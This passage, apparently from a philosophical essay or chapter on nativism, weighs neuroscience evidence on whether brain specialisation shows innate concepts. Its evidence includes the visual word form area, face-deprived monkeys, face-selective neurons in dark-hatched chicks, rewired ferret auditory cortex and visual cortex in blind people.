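The location matches less closely between readers at a finer scale. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, treat the area as a zone in which the exact spot varies from person to person. Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin deny that the region is specialised for written words, since it also responds to objects and faces. Dehaene and Cohen accept that it does, but find that it responds more strongly to words than to pictures of matched visual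 complexity. They also suggest that circuits for words and for objects may sit too close together for a scanner to separate. So readers clearly share a region, but it may not serve reading alone.

The area's responses also depend on facts that only a reader of a particular script could have learned. It responds to "RAGE" and "rage" as the same word, although "G" and "g" don't look like the same letter. It responds more strongly to letter strings that contain letter pairs common in the reader's language. It also responds differently to a word and its mirror image, which helps readers tell "b" from "d", but not to a picture and its mirror image.

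Evolution could not have prepared the brain for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until the last century. Laurence and Margolis, who defend nativism, agree that there could be no biological adaptation for reading as such.

### How the region changes as people learn

Dehaene and Cohen describe an experiment that compared adults who had learned to read as children, later in life, or not at all. The more words per minute participants could read, the more strongly their word area responded to written sentences.

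The area also develops as children learn to read. Saygin, Osher and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight, when they could. The area's response to words developed between the two scans. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* cites evidence that activity rises in the word area over the first year of school and falls in a visual region further back.

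Lior Reich and colleagues reported in 2011 that the same region was active when people blind from birth read Braille. The following year, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues found that the region also responded when congenitally blind people recognised letters that a device had turned into sounds. Vision therefore can't determine where reading is located. But in 2017 Judy Kim and colleagues found that the region also responded to the grammar of spoken sentences in blind people, but not in sighted readers. The region may therefore function somewhat differently in blind people, even though its location is the same.

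### Why reading ends up there

Dehaene and Cohen's explanation is neuronal recycling. On this account, learning to read takes over a piece of cortex that evolved for recognising objects and faces, and adapts it within limits that its earlier properties set. They list three properties that make this site nearly ideal for reading:

- It prefers the fine detail that people see at the centre of their gaze.
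- It is sensitive to the ways in which lines meet, such as T and L junctions, which help people recognise objects and also make up letters.
- It is close to the regions that handle spoken language, and presumably has strong connections with them.

Dehaene and Cohen think the third property is probably essential. A person's word area tends to be in the hemisphere that handles their speech, as one would expect if connections to language determine its location. But none of these properties restricts reading to a single place. If the usual site is damaged in childhood, the matching region in the right hemisphere can take over.

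The recycling hypothesis also predicts that scripts changed to suit the brain. The world's writing systems use the same set of line junctions, and use them about as often as they occur in natural scenes. So the word area's location may be consistent across Chinese and English readers partly because both cultures developed characters that this kind of cortex learns easily.

The connections to language regions could result from reading, but Saygin and colleagues have evidence that at least some of the relevant connections come first. They used diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, to map each child's connections at age five. From this map they predicted where the word area would be in that child's brain at eight, and could distinguish its future site from the neighbouring face area. This is more informative than a match between group averages because it accounts for differences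 between individual children. But Li and colleagues point out that five-year-olds who can't read have still been looking at letters for years.

They therefore compared scans of 40 newborns, all less than a week old, with scans of 40 adults, and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while the participants rested. Newborns have no word area yet, so the researchers used the zone where adults have one. In the babies, activity in language regions already tracked activity in this zone more closely than it tracked activity in the regions for faces or scenes. The evidence was weaker for the comparison with regions that respond to objects. Across all the language regions together, activity tracked the word zone more closely than the object regions in adults, but there was no reliable difference in newborns. A difference did appear in newborns when the researchers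 looked only at the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, but they describe that analysis as exploratory.

Some connections seem to strengthen with reading. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that a distinctive link between the word area and Broca's area emerged at about six, when reading lessons normally begin. The link was stronger in better readers and kept strengthening until age 20, the oldest age in the sample. The word area's connections to language areas in the temporal and parietal lobes showed no such change. They may be present from birth or develop earlier in childhood, as children learn to speak.

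### The Stanford study of infants' white matter

*White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture* (Kubota, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on early wiring. White matter contains the brain's long-distance fibres, and the ventral temporal cortex is the part of the brain's underside that includes the word and face areas. The team scanned sleeping infants and obtained usable data from 42 of them over 67 sessions, in three age groups with average ages of 29, 107 and 189 days. They also scanned 21 adults with an average age of 28.

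Infants cannot do the tasks that locate these areas in adults, so the researchers used the folds of the cortex to project the adult regions for words, faces, bodies and places onto each infant's brain. For each region, they calculated the proportion of its fibres that ended in each of 169 other parts of the brain. They then trained a classifier on these connection profiles from all but one participant and tested it on the one left out.

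The study tested whether the profiles depended on a region's category or on its cytoarchitecture, the arrangement of cells in the layers of the cortex. If the brain has special wiring for words, the two word regions in the study should have similar profiles. If wiring depends on cytoarchitecture, each word region should resemble other regions in the same type of tissue. The classifier identified the type of tissue correctly 97% of the time and the region's category 83% of the time. It chose from three types of tissue but four categories, so the comparison slightly favours tissue. But the two word regions also fell into separate clusters, each with a face region from the same type of tissue. The classifier did about equally well on infants and adults.

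Connections to the early visual areas followed another general rule. The parts of these areas that handle the central five degrees of vision accounted for 56% of these connections for the word regions, 52% for the face regions and 27% for the place region. Readers look directly at words, so it makes sense for reading to develop in cortex with good access to central vision.

Kubota and colleagues conclude that tissue type and position in the visual field explain the early wiring better than categories do. Kubota says in Stanford University's *Research highlights roles of nature and nurture in brain organization* that the architecture is "not so tied to the category itself". This does not explain why words and faces have separate regions, since both need central vision and their regions can share a tissue type. Li and colleagues raise the same problem and think that connections to language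 explain the separation.

The researchers define "innate" as present at birth, before the infant has seen patterns outside the womb. Their youngest group had already been seeing for about four weeks, so the study doesn't quite test innateness in this sense. They also note that activity before birth, including retinal waves, may help to organise the fibres, though on the minimal conception of innateness that would not count as learning. The wiring is also not fixed, since connections from the word and face regions to the front of the brain increased between infancy and adulthood. One word region also gained connections to central vision, while the face region in the same tissue did not. Learning to read might explain this difference between the two regions, but the study could not test this.

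### What a shared location does to the odds

Reading helps to fill in the part of the odds formula that is hardest to estimate, which is how likely a shared location would be if people had learned the thing in question. Suppose we discover that some other concept, whose origin we don't know, also activates the same region in nearly everyone. Suppose too that this would be 90% likely if the concept were innate, and 85% likely if people learned it using brains that were already wired in similar ways. These numbers are only illustrative. If we start with even odds,

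*posterior odds = 1 × 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06*

The odds are now about 1.06 to 1 in favour of innateness, so its probability has risen from 50% to just over 51%. Scanning thousands more people wouldn't make the argument much stronger, because the 90% and 85% are probabilities of the general finding that people share a location. More scans would make us more confident of that finding, but wouldn't change how strongly it supports innateness.

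Inferring innateness from a shared brain location is more convincing for someone who thinks that learned skills end up in different places in different people. If the probability of a shared location were only 5% for a learned concept, the likelihood ratio would be 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and even odds would become 18 to 1 in favour of innateness. Reading is a counterexample to the assumption behind that 5%, because it is learned but relies on a similar location in different people.

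One counterexample doesn't show that 85% is right for every concept, though. Reading became a famous case partly because its location is so consistent, and other learned skills may vary more. A concept that doesn't depend on vision, or on one set of connections, might be less likely to settle in one place. If we reduce the 85% to 45%, the odds become 2 to 1, which is still modest support. They reach 10 to 1 only if the figure falls to 9%. To choose a figure for a particular concept, we would need to look at learned skills that make similar demands on the brain.

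With the original numbers, a varying location would be 10% likely if the concept were innate and 15% likely if it were learned. Finding that the location varies would therefore change even odds of innateness to 0.67 to 1, which is only slight evidence against innateness.

### Why brain evidence seems to show more

In *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions*, Berent, Barrett and Platt (2020) tested whether people infer innateness from brain location. They told 60 participants that each of 20 emotions activates its own region of the brain, and another 60 that scientists had found no such regions. To measure belief in innateness, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely it was that hunter-gatherers with no previous contact with Westerners would match facial expressions to stories as Americans do. The average rating was 4.77 in the first group and 4.27 in the second.

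The researchers call the bias modest, and the experiment has some weaknesses. The second group also read that the scientist wondered whether emotions have any material basis in the body, so the groups differed in more than their beliefs about location. People might also expect hunter-gatherers to recognise an emotion because everyone has had a chance to learn it.

A later experiment, reported in *Public misconceptions about dyslexia* (Berent and Platt, 2021), shows the mistake more clearly. It asked 40 people about pairs of identical twins who had exactly the same trouble with reading. A brain test had diagnosed one twin and a behavioural test the other, and each test showed only that the twin had a reading disorder. Identical twins have the same genes, so there was no good reason to think one twin's problem more inborn than the other's. Participants nevertheless rated the problem as more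 biological when a brain test had revealed it, and as more likely to appear in a genetic clone who grew up in a different family. Their ratings of whether it ran in the twin's own family did not differ reliably.

Berent and Platt attribute the tendency to take brain evidence as a sign of innateness to two intuitions. People tend to think that the mind is separate from the body, and that whatever a living thing inherits must be somewhere in its body. Evidence from the brain then makes a trait seem bodily and therefore inherited. But all psychological traits, learned or not, show up in the brain. In terms of the formula, people treat brain evidence as unlikely if a trait is learned, when a learned trait is in fact certain to have some basis in the brain. For reading, that basis is in much the same place in most people.

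### The nativist reply

Laurence and Margolis don't think the word area counts against nativism. Their explanation of its location, which they call broadly nativist, is that the region's innate computational structure and connections make it uniquely suited to recognising letters and words, and that people have adapted writing over time to suit the region. On this view, the fact that reading always uses the same region is evidence of an innate bias in the cortex.

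That is a reasonable inference, and the newborn scans give it some support. But accepting it means accepting that the bias is innate and the knowledge of letters is not, and that a region can become specialised for something it did not evolve to do. A nativist who accepts this explanation can't argue that some other concept must be innate because it has a specialised region in the same place in everyone. That region might have an innate bias that makes it a good place to learn the concept.

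Both sides accept some innate structure, so whether the bias favours nativism depends on how specialised it is. Good access to central vision helps with any task that needs fine detail. Sensitivity to line junctions is useful for recognising almost any object, and it may not even be innate, since Dehaene and Cohen allow that the brain learns some regularities, such as the contours of objects, from early experience. The connection to language is the best candidate for something more specialised. How much it helps nativists depends on whether the language regions are themselves innately specialised for language, and we can't determine that from the position of the word area.

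## Faces and living things: specialisation with and without experience

Evolution had time to prepare the brain for faces and animals, but not for reading. Adults have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things, and some brain injuries destroy people's knowledge of living things but largely spare their knowledge of tools. The word area shows that learning can also produce specialisation like this, so we can't tell from adult brains alone whether evolution or learning explains the specialisation for faces. Better evidence comes from brains that developed abnormally from the start, and from animals that never saw a face.

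### Adam: brain damage on the first day of life

Adam suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16 he still could not recognise faces, although he recognised objects well enough for everyday life. Martha Farah and colleagues, who described his face recognition in 2000, found damage to the occipitotemporal cortex on both sides of his brain, the region that normally includes the face area. In 2003 Farah and Rabinowitz reported that he answered questions about living things at chance level, but that his knowledge of nonliving things was normal or close to it.

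One influential theory holds that memory stores visual properties in one place and functional properties in another, rather than separating living from nonliving things. On this theory, damage to the visual store affects knowledge of animals most because people know animals mainly by their appearance. If so, Adam should have known the non-visual facts about animals, but he did badly on both visual and non-visual facts about living things and well on both kinds about nonliving things. Laurence and Margolis conclude that the theory cannot explain his case.

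Farah and Rabinowitz draw a stronger conclusion, in five steps.

1. The damage came before Adam had learned anything about living things.
2. His remaining cortex could learn, because he learned about nonliving things.
3. He had 16 years of contact with people and other living things.
4. So the lost tissue had something that learning about living things requires, and his remaining cortex could not replace it.
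5. So, even before any experience, human brains are bound to keep knowledge of living things in different tissue from knowledge of nonliving things, and the genome specifies both the distinction and the location.

The fourth step is plausible, but the fifth goes well beyond it. Suppose a baby lost the future word area and the matching site in the right hemisphere, and never learned to read fluently. We would conclude that the lost tissue had properties that reading needs, not that the genome specifies the concept LETTER. Living things may also need a particular kind of processing. Most four-legged animals share a body plan and differ in details, whereas a cup and a hammer have little in common. Tissue that was good at telling very similar things apart would matter more for animals and faces than for household objects, even if it represented neither.

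A nativist can reply that Adam's problem was not just visual. People blind from birth learn a good deal about animals, and their brains separate animals from artefacts in much the usual way, so poor visual information doesn't explain why he performed at chance. But the missing process could be a non-visual one, such as the ability to keep items apart in memory when they share many properties, and losing it would affect every sort of fact about animals. Living things may also be harder to learn about, in which case a damaged brain might fail with them first. A child with equally early damage who knew about animals but not tools would rule out difficulty as the explanation.

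Adam's case is therefore stronger evidence for an innate processing requirement than for an innate concept. Farah and Rabinowitz tested him on facts that everyone has to learn, so he might have had the concept ANIMAL but been unable to learn much about particular animals. But the more specific the lost process was to living things, the more it resembles the innate special-purpose learning systems that nativists also accept.

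The case is also a problem for some versions of organism nativism. If a developmental programme could build the system for living things in whatever tissue was available, it should have built it in Adam's remaining cortex. It may have failed because he had lost the best sites in both hemispheres, or because the programme can only use certain tissue.

A single case can refute a universal claim. Adam is a counterexample to the claim that any healthy cortex can take over any function if the damage comes early enough, provided that his remaining cortex was healthy. But Farah and Rabinowitz draw a conclusion about everybody. Viola (2020) explains in *Beyond the Platonic Brain* that generalising from one patient relies on what Alfonso Caramazza called the assumption of universality, that a model of the normal mind and brain holds for every normal individual. Viola thinks that some maps of brain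 function hold only for groups of people who share, for example, a kind of expertise. Adam's case can't show that everyone's knowledge of living things depends on the same tissue, because the inference from his case already assumes it.

Selection is also a problem, because clinicians are more likely to write up a strange and specific loss than an ordinary recovery. We therefore don't know how many children with similar damage learned about animals normally. The infant monkeys in *Rethinking Innateness* recovered object recognition after damage to both sides of the brain. We would learn far more from giving the same tests to a series of children with early damage to both sides than from a second striking case.

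### Edward: a deficit specific to faces

Edward had developmental prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty with faces that arises during development. It probably had a genetic cause. In 2006 Bradley Duchaine and colleagues used his case to test the rival explanations of such deficits in the research literature, including four on which the problem is not really about faces:

- He might have trouble telling apart the individual members of any category.
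- He might have trouble perceiving any object as a whole.
- He might have trouble judging the spacing between an object's parts.
- He might be unable to become an expert on any category.

To test the spacing explanation, the researchers showed him pairs of photographs of faces and houses and asked whether the two were the same. In some pairs they had changed the distance between the eyes or the windows, and in others they had replaced them with similar ones. Edward detected the changes to houses normally but scored three standard deviations below average on faces. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one person in 740 would do that badly. To test the expertise explanation, they asked him which of two rotated faces, or two rotated headless bodies, matched a target. He again had great difficulty with faces but scored at the high end of the normal range for bodies. Bodies are a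 good comparison because people see them about as often as faces.

Duchaine and colleagues' other tests also pointed to a problem specific to faces, and Laurence and Margolis infer that some developmental mechanisms are specific to faces. The results do show that face recognition can fail on its own. Testing so many explanations on one person strengthened the study, since results from different patients might have conflicted only because their disorders differed.

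But a selective deficit in an adult doesn't show how the missing ability normally develops. Dyslexia often runs in families and can leave other abilities largely intact, but nobody thinks that we evolved a mechanism for reading. A genetic fault might disrupt the patch of cortex best suited to learning faces without affecting the areas around it. Laurence and Margolis add that face recognition ability is highly heritable, which means that genes explain many of the differences between people, but reading ability is heritable too.

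### Whether the fusiform face area serves faces or expertise

Edward's results with bodies bear on a long dispute about the fusiform face area. Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues named the area in 1997 because it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues suggested that people use it to tell apart similar members of any category in which they are experts. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, so both proposals predict that the area will respond strongly to faces in most people.

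To separate them, Gauthier's group trained adults to recognise "greebles", which are invented figures, and reported in 1999 that the area responded more to greebles as people became experts. The following year it reported stronger responses to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. Defenders of a face-specific area reply that faces still produce a larger response than the objects of expertise, and that greebles look somewhat like faces or bodies. Edward's case is also hard for the expertise account to explain, because he learned normally when Duchaine and colleagues gave him the greeble training in an earlier study.

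Some expertise does produce a specialised region. Viola cites a 2019 study in which Jesse Gomez and colleagues found that people who had played Pokémon games as children had a region that responded to the game's characters. It was in a similar place in each person, in the occipitotemporal sulcus, a groove beside the fusiform gyrus. The study is good evidence that childhood experience can create a specialised region in a consistent place, but weaker evidence that the face area itself serves expertise.

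Neither result would settle whether face recognition has an innate basis. If the area responds only to faces, experience could still have caused this specialisation, as it does in the word area. If the area serves every kind of expertise, an innate mechanism for noticing faces elsewhere in the brain could still provide its early training.

### Why it helps to measure before experience

By adulthood, innate specialisation and learned specialisation have had time to produce the same result. A response that appears before an animal has seen a face is more informative, because the animal can't have learned it from faces. The odds formula also shows that such studies are lopsided. Suppose that a special-purpose face system would produce a measurable response before experience half the time, since young brains are immature and hard to record from. Suppose too that a general-purpose system would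 do so only 5% of the time. The two possible results then multiply the odds in favour of a special-purpose system by these amounts:

*response found: 0.50 / 0.05 = 10*

*no response found: 0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53*

Finding a response multiplies the odds of a special-purpose system over its rival by ten, but failing to find one only roughly halves them. Late appearance is weak evidence of learning, since teeth also appear after birth and nobody learns to have them. Testing adults for a face area would not change the odds if both kinds of system produced one 90% of the time.

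The figure of 5% depends on good controls. An animal that has never seen a face may have seen curves, dark spots and contrasts, and it may have innate preferences among them. If the pictures of faces differ from the others in these simple features, a general-purpose visual system could respond differently to the face pictures from the start.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

Macaque monkeys have face patches in and around the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017), Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues followed four infants that grew up with their mothers and saw plenty of faces. They scanned two of the infants intensively from 10 days of age to over two years. The face patches were absent at first and emerged gradually over the first five or six months.

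In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether the patches need experience. The researchers wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and daily play, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They saw faces only during tests, which took at most two hours a week. The researchers compared them with four monkeys that had grown up normally.

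By 200 days, the normally raised monkeys had stable face patches, while the face-deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no face-selective responses. After excluding tissue that preferred objects, the researchers compared each monkey's map of face responses across scans and found an average correlation of 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. The deprived monkeys still had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand patches were larger than normal, averaging 311 voxels (the small cubes of tissue a scanner measures) against 202, so the deprivation had not simply weakened the whole region.

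In 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, while all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that face patches need experience of faces and that even the tendency to look at faces is learned.

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) explains how face patches could form in the same place in every normal monkey without an innate template for faces.

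1. At birth, visual cortex already contains maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points.
2. The parts that handle the centre of gaze favour small, curved shapes, and the parts that handle the edges favour large, straight ones.
3. Infants learn to look directly at faces because faces matter to them, so faces mostly activate the parts for central vision.
4. This activity strengthens the active connections, and cells that respond to similar things cluster together.

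The explanation fits Kubota and colleagues' finding that word and face regions both have good access to central vision. Livingstone's laboratory also trained young monkeys to tell human symbols apart, and the monkeys developed symbol patches in consistent places.

The deprived monkeys' hand patches fit the explanation less well. Their hand responses were strongest deeper in the groove, about where normal monkeys have them. If looking decides what each part of the map becomes, hands might have taken over the sites where faces normally go. Arcaro and colleagues point out that looking at hands in photographs doesn't mean the monkeys stared at hands all day, and they don't rule out some competition between hands and faces for territory. The result still allows for biases that the map of the visual field doesn't capture.

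The main objection is that an innate face system may have disappeared from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they write that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face patches. But they reply that nobody has found such patches at birth. They also argue that an innate system that disappears without experience is hard to distinguish from a learned one, and call the innate account "essentially unfalsifiable".

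That is too harsh, because recordings from single cells in the first weeks of deprivation could test it. Other researchers have found face-selective neurons in macaques only five and a half weeks old, long before scanners detect patches, but that doesn't tell us what the cells would do in monkeys that had seen no faces. The looking tests have a similar gap, because the deprived monkeys saw no faces until they were 90 days old, and an early preference might have faded by then.

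The experiment refutes the idea that macaque cortex grows a lasting face patch whatever the animal sees. It doesn't rule out an innate system that specialises in learning about faces, because such a system would have had nothing to learn from. Arcaro and Livingstone report that the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys began to see faces. This might be because the period for learning is limited, or because their visual experience still differed from other monkeys'.

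### Neurons in chicks that had seen no faces

Chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, so researchers can test them without months of deprivation. Rosa Salva and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, found that two-day-old chicks that had never seen the features of a face preferred simple face-like patterns. Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, looked for neurons that might be involved in this preference.

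They hatched six chicks in the dark, kept them apart in cages without reflective surfaces, and wore black masks whenever the birds could see them. When the chicks were between 8 and 12 days old, the team recorded from 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a brain region that integrates information from different senses and helps categorise objects. The chicks saw the outline of a head containing three dark spots, two for eyes and one below for a beak. For comparison, they also saw the same pattern upside down, three spots in a line, and only some of the spots.

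Of the 540 neurons, 43 (8%) responded differently to the upright face than to each comparison pattern. Shuffling the data labels showed that about 20 neurons would pass this test by chance. The study therefore provides good evidence for a population of face-selective cells, but perhaps half of the 43 are false positives. The margin over the control patterns is also modest, since 33 neurons were selective for the upside-down face and another 33 for the line, both slightly more than chance would predict.

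An analysis of the whole population makes the result more convincing. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 11 pictures a chick was seeing from the neurons' activity, so guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Using only the face-selective cells, it identified the upright face on 42% of trials. This figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had chosen those cells for responding differently to that face. But the classifier still reached 24% when it used all the recorded neurons. When the researchers left out the face-selective cells, it could no longer tell the upright face from the inverted one.

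The upright and inverted patterns contain the same spots and virtually the same fine and coarse detail, so a general preference for curves or contrasts doesn't explain the difference in response. The chicks hadn't learned it from faces either. Evidence of this kind bears most strongly on whether a capacity is innate. But the cells detect an arrangement of three spots, and the researchers didn't test them with realistic faces. An innate detector for that arrangement is much simpler than the concept FACE, and these cells may not help birds recognise individuals.

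Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, suggest that noticing that something is a face and telling one face from another may use different mechanisms. John Morton and the neuroconstructivist Mark Johnson had made a similar proposal about human infants. They described an innate mechanism, CONSPEC, that draws newborns' attention to faces, and a separate one, CONLEARN, that starts with no specialisation for faces and learns about them.

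On this view, the monkey and chick results are compatible. Cortical face patches could need experience even if a simpler detector, perhaps below the cortex, is innate and directs attention to faces. As this view predicts, the normal monkeys looked at faces before they had face patches, although Arcaro and colleagues think the monkeys had learned to do this. Monkeys and chickens are distant relatives, so an innate detector in chicks doesn't guarantee one in primates.

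### When category responses appear in human infants

Human newborns turn towards face-like patterns within minutes of birth, according to studies that Kobylkov and Vallortigara review. Most experiments test babies a little later, when they have usually had several hours of visual experience (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011, *The Evolution of Social Orienting*). Kobylkov and Vallortigara also describe a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old. The babies' brains responded selectively to an upright face-like pattern, and the signal seemed to come partly from the cortex. That method locates activity only roughly, and signals from deeper regions could have driven the cortical response.

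Emory University's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex* (2020) describes a study of 30 infants with an average age of 27 days, the youngest six days old. The infants were asleep, so the researchers measured which regions' activity rose and fell together. Activity was already correlated among the regions that form the face network in adults, and among those that form the place network. This suggests that the framework for these networks exists early, but scans of sleeping infants can't show whether a region responds more to faces than to other things.

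Scans of awake infants aged three to six months have found stronger responses to faces than to scenes, in regions that respond more strongly to faces in adults. Arcaro and Livingstone are unconvinced that these are responses to faces as such. Films of faces and films of landscapes differ in their shapes and in where movement occurs, and in young macaques their laboratory found that responses became stronger to faces than to scenes before they became stronger to faces than to objects. A later study of infants as young as two months added comparisons, but *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (2026) points out that the face films in that study were 18 clips of only eight children.

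*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports a much larger study, with usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. The infants saw pictures from 12 familiar categories of animate things and small and large inanimate objects. Each category had three examples seen from different angles, to help separate a response to the category from a response to one particular shape. The researchers compared activity patterns across the pictures and found that the cortex on the underside of the brain already distinguished categories at two months. Evolution is unlikely to have supplied a separate system for each of these categories. Such a broad range of early categories therefore fits fast general learning, or an innate sensitivity to visual features that many categories share, at least as well as it fits a special system for faces.

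By two months, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours of visual experience, much of it of faces. Age is therefore a poor substitute for controlling what an infant has seen, but it can rule out particular kinds of experience. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports that infants between two and nine months old have brain regions that respond selectively to scenes, before they have experience of navigating on their own. Practice at navigating can't have created those responses, although even a baby who has never crawled has seen many rooms while being carried.

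## Rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of blind people

The visual cortex of the monkeys that grew up without seeing faces still received ordinary signals from the eyes. Giving a patch of cortex signals from a different sense, as surgeons have done in newborn ferrets, is a stricter test of whether its function is fixed in advance. People born blind provide a natural version of this experiment, because their visual cortex receives nothing useful from the eyes but still receives signals from the rest of the brain.

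### The surgery and the rewired cortex

Ferrets suit the experiment because they are born with very immature brains. The surgery exploits the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the senses to the cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT reported the ferret operation in 1988, and Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, used it to study how the cortex organises itself. It works as follows:

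1. One day after birth, surgeons cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from the signals that normally reach it from the ears.
2. They also destroy the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain where many fibres from the eyes normally end.
3. Fibres from the eyes grow into the vacant auditory thalamus.
4. The auditory thalamus connects to the primary auditory cortex as usual, but the signals it passes on now come from the eyes.

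At this age the fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex, so the auditory cortex develops with visual input from the start.

Normal auditory cortex has a one-dimensional map, because the inner ear sorts sounds by pitch along a line. In the rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a two-dimensional map of the retina there. The fibres that carried the visual signals spread widely and overlapped, so Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, infers that the cortex made the map itself by strengthening some of the available connections.

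In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that respond best to the same angle lie together, and the groups are arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues found the same arrangement in rewired auditory cortex. The cells there were just as selective, but the layout was cruder. They also injected a tracer at single spots to see which other cells in the same area were connected to those spots.

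| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for the angle of a line | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Average size of these patches | Smallest | Intermediate | Largest |
| Main direction of the connections | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |

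The fibres from the thalamus to the cortex did not change, but Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, report that the links between the two hemispheres' auditory areas did. Sur concludes that visual input significantly altered the connections within the cortex, but apparently within limits set by the auditory cortex.

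### What the ferrets did when they saw a light

A visual map in the auditory cortex does not show what an animal perceives. Georgia State University's page on Sarah Pallas's laboratory describes the older idea of "labelled lines", which holds that activity in auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound, whatever causes the activity. Similarly, pressing on a closed eye makes people see flashes of light.

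Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this idea in 2000 with ferrets that had only one rewired hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers trained each ferret to go one way when it saw a light using its normal hemisphere and the other way when it heard a sound. Then they showed it a light that only the rewired pathway could process, and the ferret went the way it had learned for lights. The ferrets could also use this pathway to tell broad stripes from narrow ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

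The ferrets' choice shows that they treated the new signal as more like a light than a sound. This is strong evidence against labelled lines, but it doesn't show that the ferrets had an ordinary visual experience.

Some of the auditory pathway's other connections seem to keep their original functions. Normal mice learn to fear a sound faster than they learn to fear a light. In 2004 Jessica Newton, Sur and colleagues reported that mice with visual signals rerouted into the auditory thalamus learned to fear a light faster than normal mice did. The auditory thalamus has a direct route to the amygdala, which is important for learning fear, and the rerouted signals could apparently travel along it.

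### Does the input instruct the cortex?

Sur takes the ferrets to show that the function of a cortical area depends fundamentally on the pattern of activity it receives during development. *Rethinking Innateness* concludes more broadly from this and similar evidence that the cortex "appears to be an organ of plasticity". The philosophers David Buller and Valerie Hardcastle argue that if the brain has no dedicated circuits even for sensory processes, its most basic ones, it is unlikely to have them for higher cognition. They think adult brains have similar specialised areas because people have faced the same demands throughout history.

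Laurence and Margolis reply that this argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "basic". Signals from the outside world do reach sensory areas first, but it does not follow that areas for higher cognition need input from sensory areas to develop. Empiricists and nativists disagree about whether they do. Laurence and Margolis also object that one small area of a ferret's auditory cortex is a poor guide to the whole brain.

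Steven Pinker offers a different explanation of the ferret results, which Laurence and Margolis adopt. Hearing and vision may require similar computations. The brain may treat sounds of different pitch rather like objects in different places, and a sharp change in pitch rather like a movement. If so, the auditory cortex could process visual signals because it was already performing similar computations on sounds. Sur himself wrote in 1988 that the rewired animals offered a different view of some operations that normally take place in the auditory pathway.

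Laurence and Margolis add that normal visual cortex feeds many other areas, which process shape, speed, location and so on, and that none of this structure appeared in the ferrets. This is somewhat overstated, because Sharma and colleagues also recorded from a neighbouring auditory area, the anterior field, which receives signals from both the primary auditory cortex and the thalamus. Its cells were as selective for angle and direction of movement as those in normal visual cortex, though this is still far from a whole visual system. Laurence and Margolis also describe the auditory cortex's wiring as "largely unchanged". That fits the incoming fibres better than the internal connections, which formed three times as many patches as normal and ran at right angles to their usual direction.

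Pinker's explanation also gives nativists less reason to think that auditory and visual cortex are each innately specialised, because it reconciles nativism with the ferret results by making the two areas more alike in what they can compute. This need not be a problem for a nativist about AGENT or NUMBER, since selectivity for the angle of a line is very different from a concept. The evidence from blind people is more useful for functions closer to concepts.

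### Functions that survive blindness

Laurence and Margolis describe brain-imaging studies of people born blind in which areas that normally handle vision kept their function, and only the sense that supplied the input changed. If input alone decided what a cortical area does, we would expect these areas to do something quite different in people born blind.

Laurent Renier and colleagues (2010) played piano chords to people who had been blind since the age of two or earlier. The listeners judged either whether two sounds were of the same type or whether they came from the same place. Part of the right middle occipital gyrus, which helps sighted people locate things they see, was more active in the location task. The researchers then repeated the experiment with touches to the fingers and got the same result. In blindfolded sighted people, neither sounds nor touches activated the area in this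 way.

Thomas Wolbers and colleagues (2011) studied motion in a similar way. They found that in people born blind, a region around hMT+, which normally represents the direction in which visible things move, was involved in detecting the movement of sounds. Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues tested the visual system's broad division into one stream for recognising objects and another for locating them. They trained blind and sighted people for up to an hour and a half on a device that turns camera images into sounds. Both groups used the first stream to judge an object's shape and the second to judge its location.

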